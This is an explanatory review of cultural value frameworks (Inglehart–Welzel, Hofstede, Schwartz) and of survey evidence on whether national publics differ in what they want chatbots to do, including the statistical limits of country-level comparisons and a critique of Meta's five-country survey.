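# Do public preferences about AI behavior follow established cultural value dimensions?

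## What do the established maps of cultural values measure?

Cultural value dimensions are scales on which social scientists place countries, based on their people's average answers to questions about values. One scale runs from societies where religion and authority matter a great deal to those where they matter little. Another runs from societies where people see themselves mainly as members of a group to those where they see themselves as independent individuals. Researchers have used these scales for decades to study why countries differ in innovation, health and concern about privacy.

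People in many countries now use the same few AI systems, and a reply about religion or abortion that suits one public may offend another. An AI behavior preference is what a person wants an AI to say, do or refuse. If these preferences differ between countries along the dimensions that the value scales already measure, a developer could use the scales to make an informed guess about the preferences of a public that hasn't been surveyed about AI. Whether that is plausible depends a good deal on what the scales contain.

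Most of the terms used to describe cultural values come from three frameworks. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel built a two-dimensional map of countries, the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede built a set of national scores that includes individualism, and the psychologist Shalom Schwartz built a theory of basic human values. These researchers asked different groups of people different questions. Others have since added scales for cultural tightness (how strong a society's norms are) and moral foundations (separate kinds of moral concern, such as care or loyalty), among others.

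### The Inglehart–Welzel map

The map draws on the World Values Survey, which has interviewed representative samples of national populations since 1981, and on its sister project, the European Values Study. According to Leuphana University Lüneburg's *New World Values Survey* (2023), the current version covers 111 countries and societies. The map's vertical axis runs from traditional values at the bottom to secular-rational values at the top. Its horizontal axis runs from survival values (concern with economic and physical security) on the left to self-expression values (autonomy, tolerance and participation) on the right.

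Each axis is related to dozens of survey questions, but five indicators are enough to reproduce it, according to the documentation in the University of Denver's *World Value Survey Data*. The table lists all ten indicators. The last column gives their factor loadings, which Johnson (2026) reproduces in *Measuring the Machine* from the survey's own documentation. A loading measures how closely an indicator moves with its axis, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly).

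| Indicator | Answer that moves a country up or to the right | Loading |
|---|---|---|
| **Traditional versus secular-rational** | | |
| Importance of God in one's life | Not important | 0.70 |
| Whether abortion is justifiable | Justifiable | 0.61 |
| Qualities that children should learn at home | Independence and determination, over obedience and religious faith | 0.61 |
| Pride in one's nationality | Not proud | 0.60 |
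| Greater respect for authority in the future | A bad thing | 0.51 |
| **Survival versus self-expression** | | |
| Happiness | Happy | 0.59 |
| Most important aims for the country | More say for the people and free speech, over order and stable prices | 0.59 |
| Whether homosexuality is justifiable | Justifiable | 0.58 |
| Signing a petition | Has done so | 0.54 |
| Trust in other people | Most people can be trusted | 0.44 |

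The names of the axes are broader than the questions used to measure them. None of the questions for the "secular-rational" axis is about science or reasoning, and a country can move toward "self-expression" just because its people report being happier.

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, rebuilt the map from 393,536 survey responses, following the procedure that the World Values Survey publishes. It turns answers into coordinates as follows:

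1. Put the ten answers on a common scale. For each question, subtract the average answer and divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread.
2. Run a principal component analysis, a method that looks for the few weighted combinations of questions that capture as much of the variation between respondents as possible. Then rotate the two resulting axes so that each question belongs mainly to one of them.
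3. Give every respondent a score on each axis and rescale it. The horizontal coordinate is 1.81 times the first score plus 0.38, and the vertical coordinate is 1.61 times the second score minus 0.01.
4. Average the coordinates of all respondents in a country's survey. Where a country took part in several surveys, average those results too.

This reconstruction leaves out five countries, including Egypt and Qatar, because at least one of the ten questions had no valid answers there. Many of the gaps are in questions about God, abortion or homosexuality, where such countries would stand out, so the gaps are not random.

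A simpler version of the calculation can be done by hand. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, gave every standardized answer equal weight and published the mean and standard deviation of each. Take an invented country whose people rate the justifiability of homosexuality at 6.0 on average, on a scale from 1 to 10. The mean across all respondents is 3.58 and the standard deviation 3.21, so the country scores (6.0 − 3.58) / 3.21, or about +0.75. Suppose also that 45% of its people say that most people can be trusted. On the survey's coding, where 1 means trust and 2 means caution, that is an average of 1.55 against a worldwide 1.72, which gives +0.38 once the sign is turned so that trust counts as positive. If its answers on petitions, national aims and happiness work out at +0.37, +0.35 and +0.15, the five numbers average +0.40, and that is the country's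 position on the survival versus self-expression axis. In this version the typical country lies 0.40 units from the center of the map, counting both axes together, so the invented country is a fairly ordinary distance out. (Each unit here is larger than a unit on the official map, so the same gap between two countries comes out as a smaller number.)

The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) comes with a spreadsheet of countries' exact coordinates, which is better for calculations than the printed map. The printed map is drawn by hand and its positions are only approximate, according to the Institute for Futures Studies' *World Values Survey* page. Using surveys from 2005 to 2022, Tao and colleagues measured how far countries lie from the point that marks a language model's default answers. That point is 0.20 units from Finland, so their figures also give each country's distance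 from Finland to within 0.2 units.

| Country | Vertical position | Horizontal position | Distance from Finland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | Secular | Self-expression | 0 |
| Uruguay | Near the middle | Self-expression side | about 1.4 to 1.8 |
| Taiwan | Secular | Far to the left of Finland | 2.2 to 2.6 |
| Ghana | Strongly traditional | Survival side | 3.8 to 4.2 |
| Jordan | Strongly traditional | Strongly survival | 3.9 to 4.3 |

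Taiwan is about as secular as Finland but more than two units away from it on the map, with nearly all of that distance along the horizontal axis. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, list nine places that form the map's outer edge: Taiwan, Ghana, Jordan, Sweden, Iceland, Japan, Moldova, Colombia and Puerto Rico. Sweden is in the upper right. According to the Institute for Futures Studies' *Sweden, the extreme country*, this means in everyday terms that God has no natural place in Swedes' daily lives, they do not question homosexuality or abortion, and they trust other people.

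Countries with a shared religious or imperial history tend to lie close together, and the mapmakers group them into zones. *Cultural values and digital gap* counts eight zones on the 2023 map. The zones follow values more than geography. For example, *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) notes that the Philippines falls in the Latin American zone. Countries generally move toward the upper right as they grow richer and better educated, but they tend to keep their places relative to each other. Johnson cites correlations of 0.92 and 0.95 between one round of the survey and the next.

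### Hofstede's dimensions

Hofstede's scores, by contrast, come from IBM employees. Between 1967 and 1973, while working there as a psychologist, he collected and analyzed data from more than 100,000 people in 50 countries and 3 regions, according to UNC's *Hofstede's cultural attitudes research cultural dimensions*. His first analysis used 32 questions and employees from 40 countries, EBSCO reports. Studying one company made the comparison between nations cleaner, because the people had similar jobs and the same employer. It also means that the original scores describe IBM's staff and not the general public, although later studies of pilots, students and civil servants supported the results.

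He began with four dimensions:

- Power distance is the degree to which less powerful people accept and expect that power is unequal.
- Individualism, whose opposite is collectivism, is how far people see themselves as independent of their groups.
- Masculinity, in Hofstede's rather dated label, is a preference for achievement and competition over modesty and care for others.
- Uncertainty avoidance is how uncomfortable people feel with ambiguity and how much they want rules to reduce it.

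He added long-term orientation, a preference for thrift and perseverance over tradition and quick results, after a study that used a questionnaire Chinese employees and managers had helped develop. The sixth dimension, indulgence versus restraint, came in the 2000s and concerns how freely a society lets people satisfy their desires.

Of the six dimensions, researchers most often apply individualism to questions about technology. In an individualist society, as Hofstede defined it, ties between people are loose, and adults are expected to look after themselves and their immediate family. In a collectivist society, people belong from birth to a strong group, often an extended family, which protects them for life and expects loyalty in return. The dimension is about whom people have obligations to, and it does not measure selfishness or support for free markets or small government.

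Hofstede based the index on questions narrower than this definition, asking employees how important various features of an ideal job were to them. Countries scored as individualist where employees stressed time for personal life, freedom to choose their own approach and challenging work, and as collectivist where they stressed training, good physical working conditions and the full use of their skills. The first group of goals reflects independence from the employer, and the second reflects what the employer does for the worker. On a scale of roughly 0 to 100, Hofstede gave the United States 91 and Guatemala 6. Researchers still dispute whether job goals can measure so broad a concept, and Minkov (2017), in *A revision of Hofstede's model of national culture*, proposed a replacement index based on newer data.

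### Schwartz's circle and his country dimensions

Schwartz started with individuals. He identified ten basic values and argued that people everywhere recognize them but rank them differently. He also argued that some values are hard to pursue together. For example, someone who craves novelty will find it difficult to value safety and order just as highly. He therefore arranged the ten values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting values on opposite sides.

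In order around the circle, the values are self-direction (thinking and choosing for oneself), stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence (care for people close by) and universalism (tolerance and concern for all people and for nature). They form two broad oppositions. Openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) is opposite conservation (security, conformity and tradition), and self-enhancement (achievement and power) is opposite self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism). Hedonism sits on the border between openness and self-enhancement. Schwartz and colleagues later divided the same circle into 19 values.

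One common questionnaire describes a series of people, such as someone who likes to make his own decisions, and asks respondents to rate how well each description fits them on a six-point scale. Researchers often average the replies by country. *Country's value priorities in health crisis* did this for 89 countries, using 374,730 responses from the European Social Survey and 129,182 from the World Values Survey.

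Schwartz designed his own country scores separately from averages of this kind. He argued that societies face problems that individuals do not, such as how to get people to cooperate, and he described three contrasts in how cultures solve them. The first, embeddedness versus autonomy, is whether people find meaning through their place in a group or through their own ideas and feelings. The second, hierarchy versus egalitarianism, is whether a society relies on fixed unequal roles or on people treating each other as moral equals. The third, mastery versus harmony, is whether people try to change the world or fit into it.

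Schwartz needed a separate set of dimensions for countries because values combine differently at the individual and country levels. A person who wants authority over others usually places little weight on humility. But in a society that accepts hierarchy, both values are high on average, because hierarchy depends on people respecting authority and accepting a humble place under it. Authority and humility therefore belong together on Schwartz's country dimensions but not on his circle of individual values.

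### Where the frameworks agree and where they part

The maps agree most closely on individualism. Hofstede's individualism, Schwartz's autonomy and Inglehart's self-expression all separate societies that leave choices to the individual from societies that bind people more tightly to a group. *Reciprocity or community* (2021) describes the upper right of the Inglehart–Welzel map as the individualist corner. Inglehart, quoted by Johnson, thought this contrast so robust that a broad survey of basic values would almost certainly detect it.

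Still, the scores are not interchangeable. The self-expression axis includes trust in strangers and happiness, which are not part of the definition of individualism. Only one indicator on the Inglehart–Welzel map explicitly includes independence, as a quality to teach children, and it counts toward secular-rational values on the other axis. A finding about "individualist countries" can therefore depend on which index is used.

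Only the Inglehart–Welzel map has a separate axis for secularism. Hofstede's model has no religious dimension, and in Schwartz's scheme religion is one ingredient of tradition and of embeddedness. Americans had the highest individualism score in Hofstede's original data, but they are far more religious and more proud of their nationality than people in most rich countries. Big Think, writing about the 2020 map, called the United States an atypical member of the English-speaking group. A study that used only Hofstede's scores would therefore treat Americans as an extreme case, while one that used only the secular axis would place them near the middle.

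Tolerance is even more scattered across the maps. On the Inglehart–Welzel map, acceptance of homosexuality counts toward self-expression, while acceptance of abortion counts toward secular values. Schwartz puts tolerance under universalism, next to concern for nature and equality. Hofstede does not measure it directly. None of the three measures tolerance of offensive or dangerous speech, which is closer to what a chatbot's rules cover.

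### A country score describes an average

Johnson quotes Inglehart's estimate that the map's two axes account for 71% of the variation among societies. When Tao and colleagues analyzed individual respondents, the first two components accounted for only 39%. The gap mostly comes from averaging. One person's answer about petitions or trust depends on temperament, luck and recent experiences, and much of that variation cancels out when the answers of a thousand people in the same society are averaged.

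People in a country can differ widely even when the country's average is stable. The multiplier of 1.81 in the map's formula means that one standard deviation on the horizontal axis is about 1.81 units when respondents from all countries are pooled. Two people in the same town can easily be further apart than the averages of Finland and Uruguay. Researchers can also map the respondents of a single country, and the University of the Philippines' *Researchers develop a method for creating maps that show how national cultures* describes such maps as complementary to the map of countries, because each contains information the other lacks.

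A correlation across countries can even be reversed within each country. In an invented example, three countries each have two equally large groups. Every person has a self-expression score and an opinion on how many of ten sensitive requests a chatbot should answer.

| Country | Less self-expressive half | More self-expressive half | Country average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Score 1, answer 4 requests | Score 3, answer 2 requests | Score 2, answer 3 requests |
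| B | Score 3, answer 6 requests | Score 5, answer 4 requests | Score 4, answer 5 requests |
| C | Score 5, answer 8 requests | Score 7, answer 6 requests | Score 6, answer 7 requests |

The last column shows that people in more self-expressive countries want the chatbot to answer more requests, about one more for each extra point of self-expression. But each row shows that within a country, the more self-expressive half wants it to answer fewer. Something that differs between the countries, perhaps their laws or their experience of censorship, could raise both a country's self-expression score and the number of requests its people want answered, without the two being linked in any individual's mind.

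Social scientists call it the ecological fallacy to infer a relation between individuals from a relation between countries. In this example, the country scores would correctly predict that people in country C want, on average, a more permissive chatbot than people in country A, but an AI developer that applied the same rule to individual users within country C would get their preferences backward. The reverse inference is also a mistake, because a survey of users within one country cannot show that countries differ for the same reason.

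### The hypothesis

The claim under test is that national averages of AI behavior preferences rise or fall with a country's score on an established value dimension. These preferences are about what people want an AI to do, not whether they think AI is good for humanity or how a chatbot scores on a values survey.

To be testable, the claim has to name the dimension and the direction before anyone looks at the data. For instance, it could predict that publics closer to the self-expression pole want chatbots to refuse fewer requests about sexuality and political protest, and that publics closer to the traditional pole want more deference to religion. For a country left out of the calculation, its value score should also predict what its people want more accurately than the average of all the other countries does. The claim is false for a given preference if the relation across countries is close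 to zero or runs the other way, and the scores are not useful for predicting preferences in unconsulted countries if they do no better than that average.

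## What would show that AI preferences follow these values, and what data exist?

Only data on what people want AI to do can directly test whether those preferences follow cultural value dimensions. Few international surveys collect such data, and most ask how people feel about AI. Findings from those surveys can be mistaken for tests of the hypothesis, as can studies that link national culture to governments' readiness for AI or to the opinions that chatbots express.

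### Preferences, attitudes and the values of models

*When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, a report on a worldwide survey by the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, gives an example of a preference about AI behavior that developers can build into a system. Around eight in ten respondents wanted an AI that asks permission before acting in high-stakes settings, such as handling money, even if that makes it slower.

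The biggest surveys mostly collect attitudes toward AI, meaning judgments of AI in general. *Conditional Values* (2026) studies these attitudes using the eighth round of the World Values Survey. Gallup is measuring awareness, use and attitudes in more than 140 countries in 2026 (Lau and Nugroho, *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*).

Attitudes toward AI are a poor substitute for preferences about its behavior because people with the same attitude can want opposite things. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that, in interviews with users of the company's chatbot Claude, 11.7% worried that AI is too restricted and 10.8% that it is too permissive or agreeable. A survey of attitudes would count both groups as critics, even though people who find AI too restricted would like fewer refusals and people who find it too agreeable would like more pushback.

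Other studies give a values survey to the language models themselves. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compares the answers of ten models with those of individual Europeans and scores each pair from 0 to 1 for agreement. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) compares models with whole countries and finds that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 matched its six closest countries about equally well, as if its answers were an average of theirs. Even if a model gives the same answers as Germans to most questions, that doesn't show that Germans want a chatbot to share their opinions. A devout person might well prefer one that stays neutral about God.

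Some findings sound relevant but belong to none of these categories. Komatsu, Ždanovič and colleagues found that countries with higher individualism scores do better on an index of government readiness for AI, but that index doesn't measure what the public wants. Agnew, the Collective Intelligence Project's research director, reports that people in Arabic-speaking regions firmly reject the idea that AI might be conscious, while people in Southern Europe are more open to it. These beliefs about AI may well affect how people want a chatbot to talk about itself, but researchers would have to ask them to find out.

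### What a fair test would look like

A fair test would show people in many countries the same requests, chosen because values plausibly matter to them, and let people choose between answers. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026) reproduces several such requests from an OpenAI dataset. In one, creationist parents want help with a note telling their son's teacher that they refuse to allow evolution in their home. In another, someone preparing a talk at a mosque asks for points in favor of arranged marriage, without Western criticism.

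The answers people choose between must also differ in values. For the creationist parents, a chatbot could write the note as requested, write it and add a sentence about the evidence for evolution, or decline. If every answer were the requested note and only the length varied, people's choices would show only which length they prefer. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) deliberately varied its answers along value dimensions, but it covered only five countries.

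Asking people to choose between answers or rank them is better than asking them to rate each one separately, because people in some countries give higher ratings to everything. *CompanionSim* (2026) tested how people in four countries react when a chatbot behaves like a companion. Average ratings differed substantially between the countries, but the effect of the companion-like behavior did not differ significantly. Comparing only the raw ratings could have led to the conclusion that some publics like AI companions much more than others.

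Even an identically worded question can mean different things in different countries. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, had people in ten countries chat with the same model in their native languages. They then asked whether people would prefer a chatbot that was more or less humanlike than the one they had just used. This question does measure a preference about AI behavior, but people answered it relative to a chatbot they had perceived differently. They rated its humanlikeness 3.98 out of 5 on average in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. "More humanlike" therefore meant more than a higher baseline, on average, in the first group of countries than in the second.

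The samples must also be comparable in their experience with AI, which ordinary surveys seldom check. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) asked Germans and Americans how far AI output should be moderated. Germans with little AI experience were significantly less supportive of moderation than Germans with much experience, while in the United States the two groups gave similar answers. A gap between the countries could therefore grow or shrink depending on how many experienced AI users each sample contains, even if nobody's values changed.

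Finally, fixing predictions in advance helps protect against chance findings, which are easy to explain after the fact. Comparing the Inglehart–Welzel map's two dimensions and Hofstede's six with the answers to ten questions about chatbots produces 80 correlations. At the usual 5% level, about four of them will look significant even if values and preferences are unrelated.

### How many countries are enough?

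In a country-level correlation, each country counts as one observation, however many people live there or answer the survey. Interviewing 10,000 people in each of five countries still gives five observations.

The standard significance test for a correlation *r* across *n* countries calculates

t = r × √((n − 2) / (1 − r²))

and compares it with a critical value, t\*, which depends on *n*. Solving for *r* gives the smallest correlation that counts as significant:

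r = t\* / √(t\*² + n − 2)

With five countries, t\* is 3.18 at the 5% level, so the correlation *r* must exceed 3.18 / √(10.1 + 3), or about 0.88. The value dimension would have to explain more than three-quarters of the variation between countries (*r*² ≈ 0.77). The required correlation falls quickly as countries are added.

| Countries | Correlation needed for significance at the 5% level |
|---|---|
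| 4 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.44 |
| 70 | 0.24 |

Much of the research on what people want from AI is at the top of this table. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) asked 829 people which ethical principles matter to them in AI systems, but in only four countries (the United States, China, Germany and Australia). The study of Germans and Americans covers only two countries, and a correlation across two countries is meaningless because a straight line always fits two points perfectly.

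The experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues illustrates this limit. People in countries culturally more distant from the United States tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike. This is a perception rather than a preference, but the same statistical limit applies. The correlation of 0.52 is large for most social science, but with only ten countries it was not significant (p = 0.127). Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.16 to 0.87, so the data are compatible with anything from a weak negative relation to a very strong positive one. With 15 countries, the same correlation would have been significant at the 5% level.

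A study can also fail the test when the relation is real, because the correlation in a sample of countries can be weaker than the true one. For an 80% chance of a significant result, researchers need about 29 countries if the true correlation is 0.5 and about 85 if it is 0.3.

Spreading a fixed number of interviews over more countries, though, makes each country's estimate less precise. Suppose 1,000 people from 60 countries, about 17 per country, answer a yes-or-no question on which opinion is evenly split. Each country's percentage then has a standard error of about 12 points. If the true percentages typically differ from the worldwide average by 10 points, sampling error accounts for more than half of the observed variation between countries, and a true correlation of 0.5 will appear as about 0.32. With 100 people per country, it would appear as about 0.45. A good survey therefore needs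 dozens of countries and at least a hundred people in each, which means several thousand interviews.

### The largest collections of public input

Three projects have asked people about AI in more countries than most academic experiments cover. Global Dialogues, a recurring survey, has had seven rounds and more than 6,000 participants in 70 countries, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI*. Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed. OpenAI asked the public for input on its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, and published the results in *Collective alignment* (2025).

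| | Global Dialogues | Claude interviews | Model Spec input |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | About 1,000 per round | 80,508 | About 1,000 |
| Countries | 50 to 70 per round | 159 | 19 |
| Languages | 7 | 70 | English, with explanations in any language |
| Participants | Online panel with regional quotas | Claude users who accepted the invitation | People able to read English |
| Task | Answer questions, comment and vote on others' comments | Talk to an AI interviewer | Rank four chatbot answers to each prompt |

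**Global Dialogues** has the best spread of countries for its size. The recruitment company Prolific finds the participants, and *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development* (Banks, 2025), on Prolific's website, describes the method. Each region gets places in proportion to its population, so if 8.5% of the world's people live in Southeast Asia, so does 8.5% of the sample. But where participants are hard to find, people from any country in the region can take the places on a first-come, first-served basis. The number of people from each country therefore depends partly on chance, which makes it harder to compare countries.

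*The Global Representativeness Index* (Hadfield and Konya, 2026) measures how well the samples match the world's population. The index is 1 for a perfect match and gets lower as the share of the sample that would have to move to other groups to match the population increases. With people grouped by country, gender and age together, the seven rounds averaged 0.34, while the maximum for a sample of 1,000 is 0.79. After weighting to correct the imbalances, a typical round has an effective sample of 189, meaning it is only as precise as a random sample of that size. The main problems are that the samples are geographically concentrated and include too few rural residents. The World Values Survey scores lower on the index, at 0.195, because it covers fewer countries per round, but its effective sample is about 5,700, so it is much stronger on the countries it covers.

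Pooling the rounds would help. Hadfield and Konya list 7,522 participants across all seven, or about 125 per country if they were spread evenly over 60 countries. (The project's own totals vary, and the Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* reports more than 10,000 people in six rounds.) But pooling only works for questions that recur. According to the organization's *Global Dialogues* page, each round combines recurring benchmark questions with scenarios about how a model should respond and questions from partner organizations. The recurring questions lean toward attitudes. Its *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, for example, uses several rounds to track trust in chatbots, AI companies and governments. Behavior preferences are more likely to appear in the scenarios, which would provide only one round of data.

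The regional differences the project reports are also mostly about trust. In the sixth round, about one in three participants in Asia generally trusted AI companies, and their confidence in government was lower. Europeans tended to trust government more than AI companies. The closest the project comes to reporting a regional difference in behavior preferences is a remark, without a figure, that Africans and Middle Easterners strongly desire human oversight.

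Some of the survey questions could be used to test the hypothesis properly. *Democracy and AI* reports that 28% of participants thought an AI system should override established rules or authorities if it calculates a better outcome. Respect for authority is one of the five indicators of the traditional versus secular-rational axis, so if AI preferences follow these values, agreement should be lower in more traditional countries. The project reports only the worldwide percentage but has published the underlying data.

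**Anthropic's interviews** included far more people, enough that they would produce stable averages in many countries. A version of Claude interviewed people during one week in December 2025, starting from questions such as what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand. Another version sorted each person's main wish into one of nine categories, such as learning or more free time. But these are mostly hopes for what AI will bring to people's lives, so they are weak evidence of how people think a chatbot should answer a question on abortion or religion.

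What people want from AI differs by region. Learning was the main wish for 14% of people in Central Asia and 13% in South Asia, compared with 8% worldwide. People in Africa, Latin America and much of Asia more often wanted help starting a business, while North Americans wanted help managing their daily lives. Anthropic attributes these differences mainly to wealth, with people in poorer regions looking to AI for opportunity and those in richer regions for relief from complexity.

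Worries also differ by region. Surveillance and privacy concerned 17% of Western Europeans but only 7% of East Asians. One contrast isn't enough to show that individualism explains this gap. The published results cover only 12 regions, so a correlation across them would have to exceed 0.58 to be significant.

East Asia also shows why category names can be a misleading guide to values. It had the highest share of people whose main wish was financial independence, at 15%. Many of them connected this wish to family duty, even though the category name suggests an individualist goal. One Korean user, for example, wanted money to care for parents in retirement. A model that only counts categories would miss this motive.

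The sample is another problem, because all the participants already used Claude, and about 23,000 of them were in North America compared with about 2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa. In a country where few people use Claude, those who do may be more like users elsewhere than like other people in their own country. Whole populations could then differ more than they do in the interviews.

**OpenAI's exercise** has the design closest to the fair test. Participants ranked four answers to each prompt and explained their choices. The prompts were ones on which people might reasonably disagree, and OpenAI had generated three of the four answers to cover a realistic range of opinions. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time, and the disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism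 of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The value dimensions would predict national differences on at least the first two of these topics. However, OpenAI reported no results by country and left disagreement within the group for future work. Its public dataset would support only a weak test. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and the other 18 countries averaged roughly 37 people each. Each person judged between 5 and 20 prompts, so very few people from a country such as Kenya may have ranked the same answers. The English requirement probably also made countries look more alike, because people in Chile or Japan who read English well are not typical of the public there.

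### Correlations with value scores

No one seems to have published a correlation between any of these three datasets and countries' positions on the Inglehart–Welzel, Hofstede or Schwartz dimensions. *Beyond the Hype*, a project made for the Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues challenge, comes closest. It used people's open-ended comments in the Global Dialogues data to score countries, then correlated those scores with measures of development. People talked more about rules, ethics and fairness in AI in countries with higher human development (a combination of income, education and life expectancy), with a correlation of 0.69. The correlation with income per person was 0.65.

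Richer countries also tend to score higher on self-expression, so value scores might well have produced a similar correlation. But the outcome measures what people talk about, and a public that talks a lot about ethics doesn't necessarily want a stricter chatbot.

*Beyond the Hype* also found more optimism about AI in more developed countries, with a correlation of 0.45, but Anthropic found that people in low- and middle-income countries were reliably more positive. The two projects sampled different people and scored their comments differently, and either difference could explain the conflict. Rankings of chatbot answers would at least remove the need to score comments. OpenAI's rankings are public, so researchers could already compare them with value scores, though only for 19 countries.

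## Do people's choices between chatbot answers follow the Inglehart–Welzel map?

Researchers at Meta tested this directly by showing 15,000 people in five countries everyday chatbot requests and letting them choose between answers that differed in values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* describes the survey and Community Alignment, a public dataset that grew out of it. People within each country made very different choices, but choices were similar overall from country to country, and the map's two dimensions did not explain the differences between countries. This is evidence against the hypothesis, but its strength depends on whether the answers expressed the intended values.

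### The exploratory study

The researchers started with four value dimensions they thought might matter to chatbot users: the two on the Inglehart–Welzel map, Hofstede's individualism, and views on gender roles and family. About 200 people in each of five countries (the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India) took part through Remesh, an online platform where participants can write responses and vote on each other's. Participants judged ready-made answers to ten prompts and could describe a better one if none suited them. For four more prompts, they wrote the answer they would have liked. The researchers then sorted these texts by the values they expressed.

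The map's two dimensions distinguished people's preferences especially well, so the researchers prioritized them in the main survey. The finding is more convincing because participants had been free to bring up values that nobody had suggested. But the samples were small and unrepresentative, and the finding is about individuals. A dimension that distinguishes individuals within a country may not distinguish countries from one another if each has a similar mix of people.

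### How the main survey worked

The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of the same five countries. The samples matched each country's population on age, gender, education and region, and in the United States also on race. Each person saw 20 prompts, drawn at random from a pool of 60 that covered common chatbot uses, such as writing help, travel tips and personal advice. Participants read everything in the main language of their country, except in India, where half chose Hindi and half English.

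Every prompt came with four short answers generated by Llama 3.3, a Meta language model. One was the default, which Llama gave without any instruction about values. To get the other three, the researchers asked Llama for answers reflecting different perspectives on a value dimension, then picked one for each pole and a balanced one in between. Eighteen prompts concerned traditional versus secular-rational values and 24 concerned survival versus self-expression values. The comparison with the map excluded the remaining 18, which were about individualism or gender roles.

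| Prompt | Traditional or survival answer | Secular-rational or self-expression answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Traditional versus secular-rational** | | |
| Help with talking to one's mother | Show deference, because a parent deserves obedience | Treat the conversation as a problem to solve together |
| How mitochondria became part of human cells | A divine hand guides the workings of nature | Early cells engulfed bacteria |
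| **Survival versus self-expression** | | |
| A three-day trip to New York | See the famous landmarks and avoid unfamiliar neighborhoods | Explore museums, underground music venues and trendy neighborhoods |
| Making a budget | Cover the essentials and build an emergency fund | Work out what brings joy and move money there |

Answers at the secular-rational or self-expression pole scored 1, balanced answers 0.5, and answers at the traditional or survival pole 0. A person's position on each dimension is the average score of the answers they chose. The main analysis excludes prompts where the person chose the default.

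A hypothetical American participant sees six prompts on the first dimension and eight on the second, as the average participant would. On the first six, she picks the default answer three times. Her other three choices are the traditional answer about her mother (0), the balanced answer about a gift for a young niece (0.5) and the secular-rational answer about mitochondria (1). Her score is the average of these three, (0 + 0.5 + 1) / 3 = 0.5, which is the middle of the scale. On the other eight, she picks the default four times, the survival answer on budgeting (0), the balanced answer on what to have for dinner (0.5), and the self-expression answers on New York and on a headline for a travel blog (1 each). Her score is 2.5 / 4, or about 0.63, slightly toward self-expression. If she had chosen the secular-rational answer about her mother, her first score would have risen from 0.5 to 0.83.

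### Similar countries, varied individuals

In all five countries, people's scores formed a single cluster around the middle of the chart, with a substantial share in each quadrant. The researchers saw strong similarities between the countries and did not find that the two dimensions explained the differences between them.

The samples are large enough to take this similarity seriously. Even in the United States, where people chose the default most often, about 7,000 choices on the traditional versus secular-rational dimension remained. If these were spread evenly over the three answers, the national average would have a standard error of about 0.005, so a gap of 0.02 between two countries would be detectable. The researchers compare countries by plotting individual scores, and a gap that small would not be visible in the plots. A difference of 0.02 would hardly matter to a developer, because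 it corresponds to two people in a hundred switching from one pole to the other.

The variation within countries is harder to interpret because a typical American has only two or three answers left on each dimension after the default choices are removed. If someone with two counted answers on a dimension picks at random, six of the nine equally likely combinations give a score away from the middle. A public with no value preferences would therefore also produce a cluster around the middle with people in every quadrant. The exploratory study suggests that real differences between individuals exist, but their size can't be determined from these scores. One way to find out would be to check whether people who pick traditional answers on half of their prompts also do so on the other half.

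Five countries are also too few for a meaningful correlation with the map, and none of them is among the nine places that Abels and colleagues list as the map's outer edge. A survey that included Sweden and Jordan would have been more likely to find a difference. Still, France and India differ greatly in religion and wealth, so a strong relation between values and these choices should have been at least partly visible in the data.

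### Were the prompts too ordinary?

The researchers suspect that their prompts were too everyday and apolitical. The map is based on questions about topics like God and abortion, while the survey asked people about travel plans and writing help.

The list of prompts supports this explanation. None of the 42 prompts on the map's dimensions mentions God, abortion or homosexuality, and only a few of the answers touch on those subjects. An answer to the mitochondria prompt mentions a divine hand, an answer to a prompt on the origin of the universe mentions creation myths, and the prompt about talking to one's mother touches on obedience, which is part of the map's question about raising children. If the explanation is right, countries should differ more on these prompts than on productivity tips. The scores average over all the prompts in a dimension, so a difference confined to two or three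 of them would be easy to miss.

But the answers may also have been a poor match for the map's values. Several of the "traditional" answers praise diligence and perseverance and don't mention religion or authority. On the map, wanting children to learn determination counts as secular-rational, so a secular person who believes in perseverance would have been drawn to answers that the survey scored as traditional. Another prompt asks for a funny wedding toast to a groom whom the speaker used to date. The "survival" answer is a joke about being relieved not to be marrying him, which has no obvious connection to economic or physical security. In the published list, both of the opposing answers to a question about the chatbot's capabilities are labeled secular-rational, so unless this is a misprint, nobody could choose a traditional one.

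People may also have chosen the more useful answer. For example, when a user asks for keyboard shortcuts, the survival answer lists three, while the self-expression answer asks what kind of workflow the user wants to create. Anyone who just wants shortcuts will avoid the second answer, whatever their values. The researchers acknowledge that participants may have judged the answers by something other than the intended dimension.

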